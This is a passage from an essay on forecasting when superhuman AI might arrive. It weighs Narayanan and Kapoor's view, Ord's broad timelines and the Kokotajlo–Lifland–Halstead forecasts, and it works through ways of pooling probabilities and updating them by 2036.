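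Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well according to its developer, but missed two-thirds of cases when outsiders tested it. They also warn that the number of users can overstate how much AI is used. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use took up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

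They also argue that the world limits what intelligence alone can achieve. Nobody can deduce a drug's side effects without giving it to patients, and makers of self-driving cars have to test them on real roads. They expect that AI won't forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people, because chance decides so much of the outcome.

In *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, published a few weeks later, they deny that crossing any threshold of ability would bring sudden economic effects. Later in 2025, in a joint statement for *Asterisk* magazine, they agreed with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI, if it came soon, would not be normal. So the two camps disagree mostly about whether and when it will come.

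Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about adoption concerns the effects of superhuman AI. If a laboratory had such a system in 2040 and hospitals took another 40 years to use it well, superhuman AI would still have arrived in 2040. Transformative AI would be delayed, because we define it by its impact. Their point about elections is also mainly about effects. It implies a limit on how good AI can become at such tasks, but superhuman AI only has to surpass the best experts at "practically all" intellectual work, so the best experts and the best machines could still tie on a few tasks.

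Their argument about learning from the world does concern when superhuman AI will arrive. If AI can become a first-rate surgeon, manager or diplomat only by doing the job, slow adoption also slows the growth of its abilities. Google began its self-driving project in 2009 and in 2020 opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of one American city. If every profession needed a similar 11 years of careful trials, trials run side by side could all finish well before 2056. But if each round depended on what AI learned in the previous one, three rounds would take 33 years and end after 2056. Slow adoption could also delay superhuman AI by disappointing investors.

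The best reply is that AI companies can use a new model for AI research as soon as it is trained, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it or putting patients at risk. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is already speeding up progress, and even the waiting periods Amodei proposes would delay it by only a few months. This reply is strong for abilities that a model can acquire inside a data centre, but weak for skills like a surgeon's or a diplomat's, unless AI learns to draw far more from each experience than it does now.

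### From "if nothing stops it" to "will"

We can now combine these delays in one unconditional forecast. Suppose someone accepts the computing-power model's 75% chance of superhuman AI by 2056 if nothing interferes. They also expect a 10% chance of a shock that stops growth for ten years, and a 15% chance of an international ban meant to last. They think there is a 10% chance that such a ban would fail, or end early enough for superhuman AI to arrive by 2056. The chances of a shock and a ban are illustrative guesses.

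| Case | Chance of the case | Superhuman AI by 2056 in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long interruption | 75% | 75% | 56% |
| Ten-year shock | 10% | 61% | 6% |
| Lasting ban | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Total | 100% | – | 64% |

The forecast drops by 11 points but stays above 50%. Without the shock, the chance of a lasting ban would have to exceed 38% to bring the forecast below 50%. A much smaller chance would rule out near certainty. Someone who was certain that superhuman AI would arrive by 2056 without a ban, but gave a lasting ban more than about an 11% chance, could be at most 90% sure overall that it would arrive by then.

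This average is probably a little too high, because governments are more likely to ban superhuman AI if it looks close. If bans happened only in cases where superhuman AI would otherwise have arrived by 2056, the chance without a ban would be about 71% instead of 75%, and the average would be 60%.

We should correct the AI Impacts dates for possible disruptions such as wars and bans, because respondents had to assume no major disruption. The Forecasting Research Institute did not set its panel this condition, so its forecasts should already allow for such events and we should not correct them again.

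## How should humility and trends be combined into one estimate?

The computing-power model, after an allowance for wars and bans, gave superhuman AI a 64% chance of arriving by 2056. Someone who knew only the field's history would say 5 to 20%, while a simple projection of METR's time horizons gives a 97% chance that AI will be able to do career-long tasks by then. Informed people's forecasts vary about as much as these estimates. Toby Ord, in his essay for Forethought, thinks this disagreement should shape the forecast. He recommends "broad timelines", which spread the probability over many decades, rather than choosing between short and long ones.

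### Ord's case for a wide distribution

Ord gives two reasons. First, very capable, well-informed people still disagree after years of debate. Anyone who confines the arrival of such AI to a few years has to assume that nearly everyone with a different date sees the matter less clearly, which among equals should be true only about half the time. Many of those people also come from other fields, and no single person can fully judge their evidence and rules of thumb. Second, the forecasters mostly have wide distributions themselves. In a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI summarised in 2023, every 80% interval covered at least 50 years.

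Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Joining these three points with a smooth curve (lognormal on each side of the median) gives about a 62% chance by 2046 and 71% by 2056, so arrival is more likely than not by either date even though his distribution is extremely wide. The same curve gives 21% within five years, close to the 1 in 5 he states.

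Even Kokotajlo, a leading figure among people with short timelines, had a wide distribution when Ord wrote. He thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker who hears this and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away.

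A forecaster can be very unsure of the year an event will happen and still be nearly certain that it will happen within three decades. A fair summary of Kokotajlo's uncertainty about the year could therefore mislead anyone who wanted to know about 2056. He left only a 10% chance of a wait longer than about 25 years, so he was roughly 90% sure of arrival by the early 2050s. Ord leaves about a 29% chance for the years after 2056.

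Kokotajlo has since moved his forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that his median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. He changed his median because time horizons were doubling faster than he had assumed, and because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one. By August his median was November 2027, and METR's report on Anthropic has since led him to move his forecasts earlier still.

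The August forecasts for the automated coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) show how much the width depends on the forecaster.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

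These three people work together, use the same model and have read the same evidence. Their early dates are five months apart, but their late dates are 40 years apart.

Much of the gap comes from how much Kokotajlo and Halstead each trust the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo explains that he became slightly more confident because three forecasts of the automated coder, based on time horizons, company revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers, gave nearly the same date. All three use the same model of AI progress and draw on the same few years of data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probabilities from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

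Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes nobody has found yet. He had done this once before, when he moved an earlier model's forecast for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030. In August he still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, but by November he expected an even more capable AI in 2027, so the earlier correction may have made his forecast worse.

Scott Alexander does something similar over a longer period in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He bases the early probabilities mainly on measured trends. He leaves the remaining 25% for after 2045, mostly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly because some smart people think AI will develop like an ordinary technology.

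### Does disagreement justify the width?

The arithmetic supports Ord if we regard each forecaster as having some chance of being right and mix their distributions accordingly. Let x be the logarithm of the waiting time. Then

variance of x in the mixture = average variance within the forecasts + variance between their means

The second term is positive whenever the means differ, so the mixture is wider than a typical forecast. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the two kinds of variation were about equally large. If the same holds for arrival dates, the mixture has about twice the variance of a typical expert's forecast and about 1.4 times the standard deviation.

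This works only if we mix whole distributions. Averaging just the medians, Ord's 2038 and Kokotajlo's 2030, gives 2034 but discards the disagreement between them, so someone could be as confident in the new date as they were in the old one.

Some of the disagreement is also only apparent. The August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, while Ord tries to predict what will happen, delays included. Ord adds that people often describe different parts of similar distributions. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, another says that 10 to 20 years is more likely, and both statements are true of Ord's own forecast. In October 2024 Yann LeCun, usually counted among the sceptics, said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". He thought this agreed with the estimate of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had spoken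 of several thousand days. LeCun added, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that it could take much longer.

When people really do disagree, philosophers dispute how far each should move toward the other's view. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends calculate each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been right equally often in the past, so neither has grounds to prefer her own answer, and both should become much less sure. Adam Elga defends a general rule of this kind, the "equal weight view". Thomas Kelly objects that it leaves out the original evidence. If one friend calculated correctly and the other made a mistake, the first has a better reason for her answer, but splitting the difference gives that reason no extra weight.

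Unlike people splitting a bill, people forecasting superhuman AI have no track record at this range that would show who is usually right. Those who disagree about the date also disagree about most of what leads up to it, such as whether AI research mainly needs new ideas or more computing power. Elga similarly noticed that the two sides of the abortion debate disagree on so many related questions that they don't regard each other as equals, so his rule gives them little guidance. Some people also know more than others. METR's staff, for example, saw evidence at Anthropic that everyone else has to take on trust.

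Yudkowsky attacked deference more broadly in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He uses "modest epistemology" to mean the view that people should hardly ever trust their own judgement over that of experts or others who seem equally reasonable. In one of his examples, he agreed with some economists he read that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was far too tight. The bank later loosened its policy, and Japan's economy improved. He thinks outsiders could be right about this because the bank's decision-makers lost nothing personally by being wrong.

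This seems a good objection to giving every opinion the same weight. It supports a narrow forecast only if the forecaster can say what the others got wrong. Critics of the Bank of Japan could use a developed economic theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of when superhuman AI will arrive. Yudkowsky's own institute expects the timing to stay uncertain until superhuman AI exists or is imminent.

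His example does suggest asking what forecasters gain from their forecasts. Leaders of AI companies attract investors and staff by predicting AGI soon. Suppose one of them would predict AGI within five years with 95% probability if it were that close, and with 80% probability if it weren't. The prediction then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises a 50% estimate to only 54%.

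We learn more by checking the reasons behind such a prediction. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, restates it precisely enough to test, describes what progress up to 2027 would have to look like for it to come true, and concludes that it probably won't. Scholars have biases too. According to Mark Fisher and John Severini of Georgetown University in *Making AI Inevitable*, many academics have long been unwilling even to discuss such long-range questions.

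### Who has to prove what?

Fisher and Severini think that people who expect AGI face a "high argumentative burden". These people must argue that machines can be intelligent and that we could recognise it if they were, that history will keep working roughly as it has, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Anyone who calls AGI inevitable must be certain of all this.

The requirements are too strict for someone who puts the probability at 60%, though they would be fair for someone who claimed certainty. Superhuman AI only has to do the work better than people, so a forecaster needn't settle whether it is truly intelligent. Progress also doesn't have to continue at its present pace, because AI would reach career-long tasks by 2056 even if time horizons doubled only every 29 months on average.

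People who doubt the forecasts also have to justify their position. Fisher and Severini distinguish "weak" sceptics, who make long-range forecasts but expect slower progress, from "strong" sceptics, who think that nobody can make such forecasts meaningfully or that they deserve little attention. A strong sceptic can reject a figure of 70% for 2056, but she can't then call superhuman AI unlikely by that date, because that is also a long-range forecast.

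A sceptic who makes a forecast has to defend a model, and that model can be as wrong as an enthusiast's. In the early 2000s Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Ray Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use and estimated, as a rough illustration, that it would level off at about 72% of people. In the United States it is now about 92%. Inventors can also be too pessimistic about their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

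Humility therefore limits confidence in both directions. A sceptic might give superhuman AI a 5% chance by 2056 but admit a 1 in 4 chance that Ord understands the matter better. If she would accept his 71% in that case, her overall figure is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 71%, or about 21%, which is high enough that she has to take the possibility seriously. An enthusiast who starts at 99% and makes the same admission would drop to 92%.

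A government that acts on a forecast should give the public the reasons behind it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that probabilities have no authority by themselves. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. They approve of quantitative forecasts in general and are criticising estimates of the risk that AI kills everyone, but a probability for superhuman AI by 2056 also needs reasons that other people can examine.

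Overconfident forecasts can also do harm by affecting what happens. Fisher and Severini point out that companies and states that believe AGI is inevitable have a strong motive to build it first, and this race could bring it about sooner. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon can also help delay it, as when Lifland and colleagues used theirs to argue for a pause.

### Averaging the forecasts

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of superhuman AI by 2056 at 99%, 70% and 20%. The simple average is 63%. A common alternative is to average the odds, p/(1 − p), by multiplying them and taking the cube root. The three forecasts correspond to odds of 99, 2.33 and 0.25, so the geometric mean of the odds is

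(99 × 2.33 × 0.25)^(1/3) ≈ 3.87

which is a probability of 3.87/4.87, or 79%.

The geometric mean gives extreme forecasts much more influence than the simple average does. If the most confident forecaster said 99.9% instead of 99%, the simple average would barely move, but the geometric mean would rise to 89%. If the least confident forecaster said 0.1% instead of 20%, the geometric mean would drop to 38%. A single forecast of exactly 0% or 100% would determine the geometric mean regardless of the other forecasts.

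If the forecasters hold rival theories, one of which is roughly correct, and we think each theory equally likely, the laws of probability require us to take the simple average of their forecasts. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when the forecasters share a worldview, have good track records and have noticed somewhat different evidence, because someone who says 99% has then probably seen something the others missed. It often does slightly better than the simple average on short-range questions whose answers are now known.

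The geometric mean is also easier to update. If some news doubles every forecaster's odds, the pooled odds double too. With the simple average, we must also give more weight to the forecasters who found the news less surprising. In the example, doubling everyone's odds would raise the simple average from 63% to 72% without this reweighting and to 77% with it.

Both rules give a result between the lowest and highest forecasts, which is wrong when people have entirely separate evidence. If two people start at 50% and each reaches 70% for independent reasons, they should reach 84% together, because the odds multiply. But AI forecasters read the same charts and reports, and often one another, so their evidence overlaps. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says he usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone, so that people don't defer to views that already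 include deference. After he defers, his distribution is somewhat wider and its median is later. Anyone who averages published forecasts may be using numbers that the forecasters had already averaged with other people's.

The simple average seems better for 2056 because forecasters mainly disagree about what AI still lacks, and nobody has shown that their 99% deserves more trust than someone else's 70% in forecasts this far ahead. Ord leans the same way, saying that one could do a lot worse than mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil.

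### A mixture of three cases

Averaging people's estimates still means choosing which people to include. We can instead list the situations the world might be in, give each a weight, and estimate the chance of superhuman AI by 2056 in each. All the inputs below are illustrative.

| Case | Weight | Superhuman AI by 2056 in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods suffice | 40% | 98% | 39% |
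| Breakthroughs are needed | 40% | 65% | 26% |
| Deep obstacles or lasting delay | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | – | 68% |

The 98% relies on the measured trends. If developers only need to continue what they are doing, they have enough time even with a severe slowdown, and we count long bans and other lasting delays under the third case. The 65% falls within the very wide range of 25 to 93% that we found for two or three missing advances. The 15% is within the range that the history of the field alone would support.

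The weights are harder to defend. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky guesses that AI needs zero to two more innovations as important as the transformer. If so, deep obstacles would deserve little weight. Someone who takes Melanie Mitchell's doubts about benchmarks or the prospect of a ban more seriously might give the three cases 20%, 40% and 40%, for a total of 52%.

Moving ten points of weight from the first case to the third lowers the total by about eight points. With 40% on missing breakthroughs, the total falls below one half once the weight on present methods drops below about 18%. Near certainty is much harder to reach, because even someone who gave no weight to deep obstacles or lasting delay would need to be about 76% sure that present methods suffice before the total passed 90%. Someone who put all the weight on the third case would still get 15%. To go below 10%, they would need reason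 to think not only that the obstacles exist but that they will last 30 years.

### If nothing has arrived by 2036

A forecast based on trends should lose credibility if the trends don't lead to superhuman AI. How much it should lose depends on the chance of superhuman AI by 2036 in each case. We assume that chance is 85% if present methods suffice, 25% if breakthroughs are needed, and 3% if there are deep obstacles or lasting delay. These inputs are also illustrative.

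If 2036 passes without superhuman AI, we multiply each case's weight by the chance of this outcome in that case. This gives 40% × 15% = 6%, 40% × 75% = 30% and 20% × 97% = 19.4%, which add up to 55.4%. We then divide each product by 55.4% to get the new weights.

| Case | Weight in 2026 | Weight in 2036 | Chance of arrival between 2036 and 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods suffice | 40% | 11% | 87% |
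| Breakthroughs are needed | 40% | 54% | 53% |
| Deep obstacles or lasting delay | 20% | 35% | 12% |

After ten years without success, the chance of superhuman AI by 2056 falls from 68% to about 43%. Having twenty years left instead of thirty would by itself lower it to 58%. The rest of the drop comes from putting less weight on the view that present methods suffice, since ten years without success would be hard to explain if they did. For someone who began with weights of 20%, 40% and 40%, the chance would fall from 52% to 33%.

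Ord and MIRI both think we probably won't be sure of the date until superhuman AI is almost here. We could still learn a lot while we wait. At 43% we would still be very unsure, but we would no longer think arrival by 2056 more likely than not. Writing the number down now also makes it harder to claim in 2036 that superhuman AI is still twenty years away.

The reason for the delay would also matter. If governments had banned the largest training runs in 2029, the absence of superhuman AI in 2036 would be weak evidence about whether present methods suffice. If companies had spent freely for ten years and their models still couldn't choose a good research question, the probability of the first case should be even lower than 11%.

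### What to believe and what to prepare for

Greenblatt agrees with Ord that forecasts should be wide, but thinks most people working on the problem should still focus on early arrival. Few people are working on the problem now, so each can make more difference. A world that resembles the present one is easier to plan for, and he thinks early arrival is more dangerous. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at late arrival would be less useful if AI comes early. He expects AI sooner than Ord does, and gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

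Ord also wants governments to do more about early arrival. But he suspects that AI safety specialists may already focus on it too much, at the expense of work that takes years to pay off, such as founding a research field or writing a book. If such a project would have value V once complete, and p is the chance that transformative AI arrives first and makes it useless, its expected value is V × (1 − p).

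Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years. At that probability, a five-year project keeps 80% of its value, so it has to be only 1.25 times as good as one with immediate results. With Greenblatt's 50%, it has to be twice as good. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so some long projects would be worth choosing under either estimate. This calculation leaves out Greenblatt's point that work done before an early arrival may matter more.

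That point can reverse someone's plans without changing her beliefs about dates. She might give early arrival a 20% chance and think that preparation would do five times as much good if AI arrives early than if it arrives later. Preparing for early arrival then has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 = 1, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for preparing for a later date. She should prepare for the early date even though she is 80% sure it is wrong. We therefore can't infer from her plans, or from how often she talks about 2028, that she expects superhuman AI by then.

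A government can make the opposite mistake of assuming the most convenient date because the real one is uncertain. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Zvi rejects any plan that assumes we have longer than 2027 allows, and any plan that fails if the crucial events come later. In the mixture, superhuman AI has a 45% chance of arriving by 2036 with the first set of weights and 28% with the second, both higher than the 20% in Ord's example.
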